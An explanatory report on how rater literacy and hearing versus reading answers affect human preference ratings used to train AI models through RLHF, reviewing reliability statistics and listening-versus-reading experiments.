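# How literacy and speech change human ratings of AI model outputs

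## How human ratings are collected and who gives them

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on human judgment to train and test them. A rater is a person paid or asked to judge a model's outputs. Raters usually make preference judgments, in which they read two answers to the same request on a screen and click the better one. In other tasks they make harm judgments, which rate how offensive, unsafe or damaging an output is. Developers then train the model to give the kind of answers that people rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

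The usual procedure assumes that raters can read and write. However, a study or data platform may use speech instead of text, and a rater may read with difficulty or not at all. Researchers have studied these cases separately, but no published experiment appears to have varied both literacy and the use of speech in ratings of model outputs. Claims about low-literacy raters who listen and speak therefore rest partly on inference from related research.

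### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps and gets two answers, and a rater prefers the first. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents this comparison as the prompt, the two answers, and a label of 1 or 0 for the rater's choice. The record doesn't include whether the rater read or heard the answers, or how well the rater reads.

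Raters can also give yes-or-no verdicts, rank several answers, or suggest improvements in free comments, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025). Some researchers have raters score each answer on a sliding scale, then infer a preference from the difference between two scores.

From many such records the developer builds a reward model, a model that predicts which output people would prefer. It assigns each answer a number, r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

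P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. During training, the developer's software adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the first example, a choice of A would change the rewards only slightly, while a choice of B would change them more because its predicted probability was only 27%.

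The finished reward model then replaces the raters. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lodoen and Orchard explain that this gets round the shortage of human labour, since a reward model can score far more answers than people could. Liu and colleagues describe a shorter method, direct preference optimisation, which uses the same preference pairs to update the language model without training a separate reward model. In both methods, whatever influenced the raters' choices also influences the training.

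Liu and colleagues interpret the probability as the preference of a whole population, with each rater's label as one random draw from it. If the developer recruits only fluent readers, the 73% is an estimate for fluent readers and may not hold for anyone else.

Liu and colleagues also offer a less idealised model, in which a rater judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A, a rater who is careful half the time will choose A 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%). The paper attributes poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise. A rater who cannot get through two long answers might produce the same pattern, although this is an inference. Such a rater could also err in a consistent direction, for instance by judging on length or layout. Random choices weaken the signal about which answer is better, but consistent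 errors can train the reward model to favour the wrong qualities.

### Three places where speech can replace writing

A rating task has three channels. The rater reads or hears the material to be judged (the presentation channel), reads or hears the instructions, question and answer options (the question channel), and taps, types or speaks the judgment (the answer channel). A researcher can change each channel independently. For example, a telephone line can use speech for the question channel and keypresses for the answer channel.

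The distinction is easy to lose because people describe all such set-ups as "audio" or "voice". *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared raters who heard model answers with raters who read them. The listeners still saw the earlier conversation as text, scored the answers with an on-screen slider, and could type a comment explaining their choice. A smaller follow-up turned the earlier conversation into speech as well. The main experiment therefore changed only the presentation channel, and its findings are about people who can read, because a person unable to read could hardly have taken part.

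### What literacy means for a rater

Rater literacy here means how well a rater reads and writes the language of the task. Years of schooling are easy to ask about but are only a rough measure of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly richer countries, tests adults in its Survey of Adult Skills and reports literacy on a scale from below Level 1 to Level 5. Adults who do not reach Level 2 cannot take in information from long texts that contain some distracting material. According to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, 61% of adults who did not finish upper secondary school fall short of Level 2, compared with 30% of those who did and 13% of those with a tertiary qualification. Accepting only graduates as raters would therefore let in some weak readers and exclude many people who read well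 enough.

Fluency in the task language is different from literacy. In the latest round of the survey, interviewers gave a short interview in one of 43 languages to adults who could not complete the background questionnaire because of a language barrier. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 91% of these adults were born abroad and 31% had a post-secondary education. An engineer who has just arrived in Denmark may read Arabic easily but no Danish. Hearing the Danish text read aloud would do little for that engineer, but it could greatly help a native Danish speaker who never learned to read properly. A study that uses a single "low literacy" label groups these two raters together.

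Literacy statistics do not measure familiarity with surveys. A person who reads well may never have used a 1-to-100 slider, or may not know that the researcher expects raters to use the full range.

Worldwide statistics use a very low threshold for literacy. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, counts people as literate if they can read, write and understand a short, simple statement about their everyday life (the definition that accompanies the World Bank's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for the World*). By that measure, at least 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy skills in 2024, according to UNESCO data that the Indonesian broadcaster RRI cited in *International Literacy Day 2026* (2026). Two-thirds of them are women (UN DESA, *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*). An earlier UN page, the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*, gave 754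 million for the same year, so the count is uncertain by a few per cent. The adult literacy rate was 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

Someone who passes this test may still be unable to compare two chatbot answers. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) cautions that the figures do not show whether a person can fill out a job application or read health instructions. Rating is often harder than either task because the answers can be long. In a quarter of the pairs that Broukhim and colleagues used, one answer was at least 449 characters (roughly 75 words) longer than the other, and a rater would have to read that extra text as well as the rest of both answers.

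The OECD's test comes closer to what a rater has to do. On average across the OECD countries in the 2022–23 round, 26% of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Adult literacy skills*. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated. Those below it manage short, simple sentences at best. (A higher OECD figure, 31%, covers adults who are weak in literacy or numeracy, and so overstates the number with reading difficulties.)

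Most of these adults can read a sentence. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, people in the middle of the Level 1 band judged correctly whether a sentence made sense about nine times in ten, but they needed around 6 seconds per sentence, where the strongest readers needed about 4. The analysts sorted adults with low skills by speed (faster or slower than 5.5 seconds) and accuracy (fewer than two mistakes, or more). This gave four groups of similar size:

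| | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Fluent readers | Effortful readers |
| Inaccurate | Surface readers | Struggling readers |

Surface readers are perhaps the most difficult group for rating work. They finish quickly, so a check on completion time would not identify them, and the OECD's data cannot separate rapid guessing from low engagement or a preference for speed. Effortful readers might give sound judgments if the task allowed them enough time. The sentence results also suggest that many low readers could manage a short written question but would struggle with the long answers it asks about. Hearing the answers would probably help these readers more than hearing the question. For people who cannot read at all, any written part of the task is a barrier.

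### How developers have chosen their raters

The documented examples of AI developers screening raters date from the early years of RLHF, around 2022, and favour people who are good with text. Lodoen and Orchard reviewed the field and report that researchers screen raters in advance and typically prefer a minimum educational qualification. For its GPT-3 models, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, on the hypothesis that they would be better judges of which answers were helpful and harmless. Those raters agreed less often, 63% of the time. Because the two companies set different tasks, this difference neither supports nor refutes Anthropic's hypothesis.

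Lodoen and Orchard also report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, while Anthropic's were largely white crowd workers. Many of the Filipino and Bangladeshi raters presumably read English as a second language, so fluency could affect ratings even among those who passed every test.

More recent accounts describe checks on raters already at work. Liu and colleagues say quality control now relies mainly on expert monitoring, in which an expert reviews a sample of a rater's labels. They find this poorly suited to preferences, because two careful people may legitimately disagree, and propose checking whether each rater's own answers are consistent. Companies also collect preferences from the public. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks an ordinary user to pick between two responses, and presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train later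 reward models. Academic studies tend to recruit raters through online marketplaces. Broukhim and colleagues used one called Prolific to recruit 106 people in the United States. They excluded anyone with no English and dropped 12 people who preferred a nonsensical answer to a coherent one in an attention check. Their methods include questions about education and English proficiency but no reading test.

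These organisations could have ended up with hardly any low-literacy raters without deliberately excluding them. Someone who reads poorly is unlikely to sign up on a website to do written piecework, and ordinary filters can then remove most of those who do. Suppose that an education requirement leaves a pool in which 13% are low readers, the OECD's figure for graduates, and that half of the good readers and 5% of the low readers then pass a writing test. Low readers would make up about 1.5% of those who remain, compared with a quarter of adults in OECD countries. The pass rates are invented to illustrate how two filters can combine. Expert monitoring could reduce the share of low readers further if they weigh answers differently from experts.

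The few low readers who get through are also hard to identify afterwards, because without a reading test nobody can separate their ratings from the others in a published dataset and compare them. Learning how low readers rate model outputs will therefore mostly require new data. One way to get it is through speech-first data platforms, which collect judgments mainly through voice recordings or phone calls.

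### How far raters agree

Since individual ratings are noisy, researchers report inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different raters' scores for the same items agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Two people choosing by coin flip would agree half the time, and even honest raters may not agree much more often. If the Bradley-Terry probability is 73%, as in the example above, two independent raters will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 for both choosing A, plus 0.27 × 0.27 for both choosing B).

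The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of agreement between raters who score answers on a scale. Scores vary partly because people find some answers better than others, and partly because raters differ in strictness, taste and attention. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from the answers. A value of 1 means that all raters give the same answer the same score, and a value of 0 means that knowing which answer someone rated doesn't help predict the score.

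Averaging over several raters lets their individual quirks cancel out. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Broukhim and colleagues measured r at 0.312 for raters who heard the answers and 0.241 for raters who read them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about nine raters per answer, the formula gives 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, which matches the reliabilities they reported for the averages. Four raters would reach only 0.64 and 0.56. Eighteen would reach 0.89 and 0.85, a rather small gain for twice as many raters as nine. Reliability also varies with the task. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reported single-rater reliabilities between 0.492 and 0.545 for humans on three criteria. At 0.492, three raters would be enough for their average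 to reach 0.74.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Averaging removes errors peculiar to each rater but keeps those they all share. If every rater in a panel favours longer answers (length bias), adding raters makes the average more repeatable but does not reduce the bias. A shared bias can even raise the intraclass correlation, because it makes raters' scores more alike. Selecting raters for their agreement, as OpenAI did, also tends to raise it. A panel of nine good readers can therefore reach a reliability of 0.8 even if nine weak readers would have given a different average, and no statistic computed from the panel's own ratings would reveal the difference.

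## Preferences when answers are heard instead of read

Two panels of raters can each give repeatable scores and still prefer different answers. When Broukhim and colleagues gave readers and listeners the same pairs of chatbot answers, the two groups preferred the same answer, by average score, for only 53% of the prompts, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since two groups of readers would also disagree on some prompts. Other results from the experiment suggest that hearing the answers changes preferences, but only on some prompts and in no consistent direction.

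### The same words on screen and in a synthetic voice

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from the unguided conversations in PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. In PRISM, people talked with language models and scored the answers. About 30 of the prompts asked for an opinion or advice, 25 were factual questions, and none asked for code. Sixty-four prompts followed earlier turns of a conversation, which both groups of raters read on screen. The researchers removed offensive and distressing material and left out safety and refusal cases, so the results apply to judgments of preference, not harm.

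Text-to-speech software read every answer to the listeners in the same female voice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read or listen, and 48 readers and 46 listeners passed the attention check. Each person judged up to 20 pairs of answers, which gave each answer about nine raters in each group. Raters scored the quality of both answers from 1 to 100 on sliders that showed no numbers, then chose answer A, answer B or a tie. Listeners also rated the audio quality.

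By chance, more readers than listeners had a bachelor's degree (60% versus 44%). Controlling for education did not change the effects of listening instead of reading. This is modest evidence that the difference in schooling does not explain those effects, but little can be inferred about literacy because everyone in the study could read.

A reliability of 0.5 is commonly considered moderate and 0.75 good. According to the reliability formula, three listeners would reach 0.58 and three readers 0.49, so it would take a fourth reader to pass 0.5. Seven listeners or ten readers would reach 0.76. However, single-rater reliability did not differ significantly between listeners and readers, so switching to audio might not reduce the number of raters needed by three.

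### How listeners and readers differed

When listeners stated a preference, their scores for the two answers differed by 27.9 points on average, compared with 41.7 points for readers. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that listeners have a narrower decision threshold, meaning they need a smaller difference to name a winner.

On a subset of 30 prompts, listeners declared ties 34% of the time and readers 36%. Listeners should have declared more ties than readers if the answers sounded more alike than they looked. On two subsets of 30 prompts, the difference between listeners and readers remained after the researchers divided each gap by the spread of that rater's own scores, so it was not just a result of listeners using a smaller part of the slider. The threshold interpretation therefore looks sound for this set-up, and it matters to developers who turn scores into preference labels with a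 fixed cut-off.

Both groups scored longer answers higher, but the length bias was about 40% larger among readers, plausibly because listeners cannot skim an answer or judge its size at a glance. However, the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). The length bias also varied by voice when the researchers later repeated the audio task on 30 prompts. The length coefficient was 5.3 for text and 4.7 for the original voice, while three new voices gave 1.8, 3.0 and 6.7, the last a stronger bias than for text. The estimates for the new voices are rough because each had only 15 to 17 raters.

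Raters also tended to favour the answer presented last, a recency effect. Among listeners, the first answer scored about 2.6 points lower than the second, and the effect did not differ significantly between listeners and readers. Because the researchers varied the order, the effect largely cancels out in the averages, but it still distorts individual judgments. Listeners could partly counter it by replaying clips, and in 23% of audio trials they went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

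Perceived audio quality was more strongly associated with the scores than length or order was. When listeners rated a clip's audio quality one standard deviation higher, they scored the answer 7.8 points higher. A pleasant voice may make an answer seem better, or a good answer may make the voice seem better. Controlling for perceived audio quality reduced the recency effect only slightly, to 2.3 points, and barely changed the length effect.

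Listeners took longer than readers, averaging 136 seconds per pair compared with 79, but did not find the task harder. In 658 written comments explaining their choices, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers used "detail" and "response" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners consider whether an answer serves the person, while readers examine its content. Word counts from optional comments are weak evidence for a difference in reasoning, but some of the largest disagreements fit this explanation.

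One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish. Answer A gave three facts with some elaboration, and answer B gave one. Readers scored A at 82 and B at 48, and one of them complained that B "only gave one". Listeners scored A at 58 and B at 91, and one objected that A had gone off course by giving three facts when the user had asked for one.

In another case, a film recommendation ended with an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers dismissed the ending as "extra junk" and scored the answer 68, against 66 for its rival. Listeners had to hear all of it, and scored the answer 34, against 75 for the rival.

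Listeners can also miss faults that readers notice. One answer, meant to be a six-month storyline for professional wrestling, broke off halfway and crowned its champion after three months. Readers rated it 45 and the other answer 73. Listeners rated it 90 and the other answer 73, and one praised the story while noticing "glitch sounds". It is much harder to check whether a plot covers six months when listening to 72 seconds of speech than when reading.

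### How much of the disagreement is noise

The panels' reliabilities, 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, don't show that each panel had settled preferences, so the 53% agreement between them need not reflect the channel. The reliabilities describe the scores of individual answers, while a preference depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose the two answers to one prompt deserve 85 and 84, and the two answers to another deserve 45 and 44. Raters could agree very well about which answers are good and which are poor, and still pick the winner of each pair almost at random.

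Low agreement between raters suggests that many pairs were this close. Within each channel, raters' choices between A, B and a tie agreed hardly better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues think the recency effect is the likely cause, because raters heard or read the answers in different orders. But an effect of two or three points seems too small to explain the low agreement alone, since the typical declared preference involved a gap of 20 points or more. Close pairs would also lower agreement.

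The researchers also checked how often a single rater picked the same winner as the whole panel, and found 60% in audio and 61% in text. They give chance as about 50%. That is too low a baseline if the rater belongs to the panel, because the panel's average then includes the rater's own scores. One of nine people scoring at random would match the average of all nine about 61% of the time. (The comparison is inexact, since some raters gave both answers the same score.)

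A better check is to split a panel in half and count how often the two halves pick the same winner. Broukhim and colleagues report this for what appear to be only 30 prompts. The halves agreed on 54.3% of winners in text and 56.4% in audio. By the researchers' own criterion, disagreement between readers and listeners is evidence of a real difference only if they agree clearly less often than two halves of the same panel do. Readers and listeners agreed on 53% of winners, which is not clearly lower.

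Half-panels are noisier than full panels, though, so the comparison needs an adjustment. If the gaps between answers follow a bell curve centred on zero, two panels whose gaps have a correlation of ρ pick the same winner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The split-half results correspond to correlations of 0.13 for readers and 0.20 for listeners. The reliability formula raises these to 0.24 and 0.33 for full panels. If readers and listeners had identical underlying preferences, their gaps would correlate at about 0.28, the square root of 0.24 × 0.33, and they would pick the same winner 59% of the time. With 100 prompts, the observed 53% agreement has a margin of error of about ten points, so the count of winners cannot show whether hearing answers instead of reading them made a difference. Split-half figures for all 100 prompts would give a firmer answer, but they appear to be unpublished.

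Broukhim and colleagues found that a model in which the effect of hearing instead of reading the answers varied by prompt (random slopes) fit the ratings substantially better than a model with a single common effect. The average effect was not significantly different from zero, but the effects on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 12.93 points. Hearing the answers therefore moved preferences by a dozen points or so on a typical prompt, towards one answer or the other.

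A rough calculation from other figures in the paper supports this. On a subset of 30 prompts, the unexplained variance of a single score was 470 for readers and 357 for listeners. A gap involves two scores, and each panel averages about nine gaps, so chance alone would make the two panels' gaps differ with a standard deviation of

√((2 × 470 + 2 × 357) / 9) ≈ 13.6 points

If the channel had no effect, chance alone would produce a median difference of about 9 points. The observed median across the 100 prompts was 13. Removing the part due to chance leaves a real variation of about 14 points, close to the model's estimate. The largest difference expected by chance among 100 prompts is around 37 points, but the fish question reached 67, the wrestling story 45.5 and the film recommendation 43.5. The fish question's difference, at least, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

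The winner differed between reading and listening for 68% of prompts that depended on the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of prompts that made sense alone. Noise alone would produce a flip rate of at most 50% on average, so 68% suggests real reversals. The overall flip rate implies that only about 36 prompts depended on earlier conversation, which puts 68% roughly two standard errors above 50%. Results by topic were similar, with flips for 83% of the 12 follow-up requests and 36% of the 25 factual questions.

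Nobody can yet predict which prompts will lead people to prefer one answer when reading and the other when listening. The type of prompt did not significantly predict how much preferences differed between reading and listening (p = 0.22). The difference in length between the two answers was a better predictor, but it explained only about 5% of the variation.

### Other voices, and a conversation heard aloud

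The main experiment used a single, rather even voice, and its listeners still read the earlier conversation. Broukhim and colleagues tested both features in follow-ups with new raters. One test replaced the voice on 30 prompts. The other took 30 prompts with a conversation history and converted the history to speech too, using either one voice for both speakers or separate voices for the user and the chatbot. The researchers focused on the gap behind a declared preference and measured how much closer each change brought listeners to readers. The table gives their model-adjusted averages and, in the last column, the shares calculated from them.

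| What raters read or heard | Mean gap (points) | Distance from readers | Share of audio–text difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice test** | | | |
| Text | 39.0 | | |
| Original voice | 27.9 | 11.2 | |
| Male voice, same software | 26.5 | 12.6 | None |
| Second female voice, other software | 26.4 | 12.7 | None |
| Most expressive voice | 34.7 | 4.3 | 61% |
| **History test** | | | |
| Text throughout | 32.8 | | |
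| History read, answers heard | 18.7 | 14.1 | |
| All heard, one voice | 15.4 | 17.5 | None |
| All heard, two voices | 28.3 | 4.6 | 68% |

The most expressive voice, from software called Chatterbox, varied its pitch almost twice as much as the original and reduced the difference by 61%. This could be due to chance, since the 6.9-point difference between Chatterbox and the original voice had a 95% interval from −5.1 to 18.8. If the effect is real, a flat delivery may make listeners' judgments less emphatic, but speed could also explain it, because Chatterbox spoke at 200 words a minute against the original's 158. The male voice also varied its pitch about 50% more than the original, yet it did not reduce the difference.

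How much listeners like a voice can also differ from how human they find it. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners compared commercial voice systems on both. Rime's system had a 68% chance of beating an average rival on human-likeness and a 49% chance on conversational preference. Google's had a 33% chance on human-likeness and a 49% chance on preference. A researcher who picks the most human-sounding voice for a rating task may therefore not get the one raters prefer.

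The history test is more relevant to raters who cannot read, because they would have to hear the whole exchange. With two voices, listeners' gaps grew most of the way to the size of readers' gaps. Single-rater reliability on these prompts was also similar and very low, at 0.069 for listeners and 0.085 for readers. This suggests that the gaps were smaller in the main experiment partly because it mixed a written conversation with spoken answers. The evidence is again not quite firm, because the difference between hearing and reading the history was 9.6 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 19.2, which just includes zero. Similar gaps also don't mean that listeners would choose the same answers as readers.

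When both speakers had the same voice, ten of the 22 raters gave nearly the same score to everything, compared with two of the 23 who heard two voices. The ten may have lost track of who was speaking and stopped paying attention, although Broukhim and colleagues cannot rule out an unlucky sample. The slower half of the one-voice group, who presumably took more care, had an average gap of 19.6 points, about the same as listeners who had read the history.

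### An earlier survey of the same answers, read and heard

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) studied what people dislike about written answers when they hear them. They chose 80 prompts that someone might give a voice assistant, such as why camels can survive for long without water. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Amazon's text-to-speech software read them aloud. Three raters judged each version of an answer, text or speech, on six criteria, using a scale from 0 to 2. Every rater did both reading and listening tasks, in random order, and saw no text when listening.

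| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness did not differ significantly between reading and listening. The other three scores were significantly lower when people listened, and the length score fell the most. Answers could get the same low length score for being too short or too long, but about nine in ten of the low scores came from people who found the answer too long. A similar share of the low scores for amount of information came from people who found that the answer contained too much.

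The lack of a difference in helpfulness is less informative than it looks. An average of 1.95 out of 2 means that at most about one rating in twenty fell below the top mark, so the scale had almost no room to show an improvement and would show a decline only if raters became noticeably harsher. GPT-4 handled these everyday questions well in both text and speech, but harder questions or weaker answers might have revealed a difference.

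The raters may also have absorbed some of the researchers' expectations. Before joining the larger rating tasks, they had to make ten practice judgments that matched the researchers' own reasonably closely. Those who didn't received feedback and another attempt. Based on radio practice, Cho and colleagues expected listeners to want shorter and simpler answers. The practice rounds could have taught raters to look for excessive length, although the drop from 1.70 to 1.44 seems large for that to be the whole explanation.

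### How the two studies fit together

Cho and colleagues' listeners complained that answers were too long, whereas Broukhim and colleagues' listeners gave longer answers somewhat higher scores. These findings can both hold because the two groups answered different questions. A listener may find an answer longer than necessary and still rate it above a shorter one that leaves something out. Both results are compatible with length raising ratings less when answers are heard than when they are read. Cho and colleagues also found a limit to the benefit of shorter answers when they adapted models for speech, since the best-performing version of one model, Falcon, wrote slightly longer answers than the original.

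In both studies, hearing an answer also did not shift its overall rating much on average. Cho and colleagues found no change in helpfulness, and Broukhim and colleagues found no significant average effect of the channel. The later experiment shows how an average can hide changes in which answer people prefer. If speech helps one answer on some prompts and its rival on others, the shifts cancel out in the average even though the preferred answers change. A survey that averages scores over 80 single answers would miss these changes, which matter because reward models are trained on choices between answers.

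*Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) objects that Cho and colleagues' human judgments mix helpfulness with suitability for speech. This is a fair criticism of SpeechPref, a set of preference judgments that Cho and colleagues collected from listeners for training, because each judgment is a single choice that covers everything the listener likes or dislikes. The criticism applies less to the survey, which scored helpfulness and length separately. It also applies to Broukhim and colleagues' main quality slider. When a listener gave the rambling film recommendation 34 points, the score reflected both the content of the answer and the annoyance of having to hear all of it.

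Both studies used answers that models had written for a screen, but people who talk to a chatbot usually hear much shorter ones. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), Claude's median answer was 76 words in its voice interface and 217 in its text interface. Gemini's and Grok's spoken answers were about a ninth as long as their written ones, while ChatGPT's were about the same length. Developers also judge voice products by a different standard. The scoring instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, recommend two to four sentences and a level of detail that suits "someone listening to -- not reading -- the response".

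The complaints about length may therefore be weak evidence about today's voice assistants. They still matter to a developer who wants low-literacy raters to judge ordinary chatbot answers, because those raters would hear long written answers read aloud. Shortening the answers first would make the task easier, but these raters would then judge different outputs than the other raters.

No one appears to have repeated either study directly, and the closest work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't compare listeners' preferences with readers'. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They turned the conversations into speech to test whether AI models that process sound could rank the chatbots as people do. For the human rankings, they used the original votes, which people had cast after reading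 the answers. They therefore assumed that readers' preferences also hold for speech, which Broukhim and colleagues question.

AI models are a doubtful substitute for the missing listeners. Broukhim and colleagues had three models score the same clips, and the models' scores correlated with listeners' average scores at 0.70 to 0.72, at least as high as for text. The models broadly agreed with listeners about which answers to rate highly, but they may not share people's biases. Manakul and colleagues found that their audio judges were biased towards longer answers and influenced by the order of the clips.

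Order effects can be far larger in AI judges than the 2.6 points found in human listeners. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one AI judge comparing clips with richer and plainer content picked the second clip in 91.6% of the cases where it chose a winner. After averaging over both orders, the AI judges still consistently preferred richer content, whereas 15 human listeners were near chance. The listeners were choosing the clip with better naturalness and speech quality, so their choices don't show how they would have rated the content as an answer.

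## Accuracy, memory and time when judging by ear

The preference experiments cannot show whether listeners or readers judge better, because no film recommendation is the correct one to prefer. Search-engine research includes tasks with correct answers, such as the one in *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), where online workers read or heard a passage and decided whether it answered a search query. This is simpler than rating a chatbot's answer, but workers still have to understand a question, take in a text and judge how well the text answers it.

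### Judging whether a passage answers a query

The 40 queries came from TREC, a series of search-engine tests that the US standards agency NIST organises. NIST's assessors had already graded passages for each query, and Roy and colleagues treated these grades as correct. For each query they picked one relevant, one somewhat relevant and one irrelevant passage, and every participant judged one of the three.

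All 49 participants were native English speakers, and 39 had a degree. Twenty-five read the passages and 24 heard them in a synthetic male voice. Both groups read the query on screen and clicked a verdict, so the experiment changed only how the passages were presented. Listeners could pause or restart a clip but could not skip ahead or speed it up, and the verdict buttons appeared only after half the clip had played.

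Readers matched the NIST grade on 68.4% of passages and listeners on 65.9%. The difference was not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 7.5 percentage points. They chose that limit because earlier work had found that search-ranking models tolerate errors in up to 10% of their training data, though reward models may tolerate fewer. The difference fell within the limit (p = 0.02), so "equal accuracy" here means that any advantage for readers is probably below about seven points.

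| Passage length | Readers correct | Listeners correct | Readers' time | Listeners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short (12–32 words) | 66.7% | 67.7% | 14 s | 17 s |
| Short (33–53 words) | 74.5% | 64.1% | 15 s | 25 s |
| Medium (54–74 words) | 66.5% | 72.4% | 15 s | 28 s |
| Long (90–120 words) | 61.0% | 61.5% | 21 s | 31 s |
| Very long (121–151 words) | 74.0% | 64.0% | 22 s | 45 s |

Listeners needed 30 seconds per passage on average and readers 18, about the same ratio as in Broukhim and colleagues' preference task. On passages of more than 120 words, listeners took twice as long as readers. At the study's pay rate of £11 an hour, each judgment of these longer passages cost about 7 pence from a reader and 14 pence from a listener.

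The effect of length on accuracy is much less clear. Listeners did ten points worse than readers on very long passages, but they also did ten points worse on short ones and six points better on medium ones. Passage length had no significant effect on accuracy, whether people listened or read. Each participant judged only eight passages of each length, so every difference in the table has a margin of error of roughly eight to twelve points. Roy and colleagues report equivalent accuracy between listeners and readers for very short and long passages, but the spread of scores looks too wide to support equivalence within 7.5 points at any single length.

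The paper also concludes that listeners judged very long passages less reliably. About eight people in each group judged each passage. The readers' majority verdict was right for 92% of the very long passages and the listeners' for 79%, a difference of three passages out of 24. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the NIST grades (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for readers and 0.48 for listeners, but the gap was nearly as large for short passages (0.67 and 0.49). The conclusion about very long passages is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The experiment also used no passages longer than 151 words, and many written chatbot answers are longer than that.

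People with stronger inhibition, the ability to ignore irrelevant material, seem to judge more accurately by ear. Participants took a Stroop test, which measures how much people slow down when identifying the colour of a word's letters if the word names a different colour, such as "blue" in red letters. A smaller delay indicates stronger inhibition. Listeners with stronger inhibition judged 70.5% of passages correctly, and those with weaker inhibition 59.5%. Readers with weaker inhibition scored 70.0%, so weaker inhibition seemed to reduce accuracy only when listening. Roy and colleagues suspect that background noise, which they did not control, caused the difference. The groups had only about a dozen people each, and this was one of many tests (p = 0.03), so the result needs repeating.

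The Stroop test would also be misleading for selecting low-literacy listeners. It measures inhibition by asking people to name the ink color of a color word while ignoring the word's meaning, which is hard for fluent readers because they read automatically. Someone who can't read "blue" has no meaning to ignore, so they would appear to have excellent inhibition.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind after seeing or hearing it, made no significant difference to accuracy. This is surprising because listeners cannot look back at what they have heard. Participants may have had little to remember, since they heard one passage at a time and could always see the query.

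### Why earlier studies favoured text

Two earlier experiments had found an advantage for reading. In the first, *Users' perception of relevance of spoken documents* (Tombros and Crestani, 2000), people judged search results. Roy and colleagues report that participants were faster and more accurate when they read the list on screen than when they heard it in person or by telephone. Participants also struggled to pick out the query's keywords in the synthetic speech of the time, which was far cruder than today's.

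Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces*, tested 69 online workers and 36 people in a laboratory. Each task presented five Google results, and participants picked the most useful, the second most useful and the least useful. The researchers counted how many of these choices matched Google's own ranking. Reading produced about 0.17 more matches per task than listening, or one more in every six tasks. Reading gave no significant advantage in identifying the top result.

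The tasks differed in how much listeners had to remember. Roy and colleagues' participants compared one passage with a query, while Vtyurina and colleagues' participants had to remember five clips of 11 to 29 seconds well enough to rank them, using only a play/stop button. A listener can find the best result by remembering only their favourite so far. Choosing the second best and the worst as well requires remembering more, which may be why accuracy fell only for the full set of choices.

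The studies also used different material and answer keys. Roy and colleagues used passages they had tidied up for speech, while Vtyurina and colleagues joined a title, a web address and a snippet that often broke off mid-sentence. Google's ranking is a weaker standard than a NIST grade, since a participant who disagrees with Google may be right.

Participants' impressions of the work also conflicted. In Vtyurina and colleagues' laboratory study, everyone tried both channels, and they rated listening as more mentally demanding than reading (median 55 against 32.5 out of 100). Roy and colleagues' listeners, who had no text version to compare with, reported less frustration than the readers (1.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own performance higher (5.7 against 4.2) but were no more accurate, so a listener's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the judgment.

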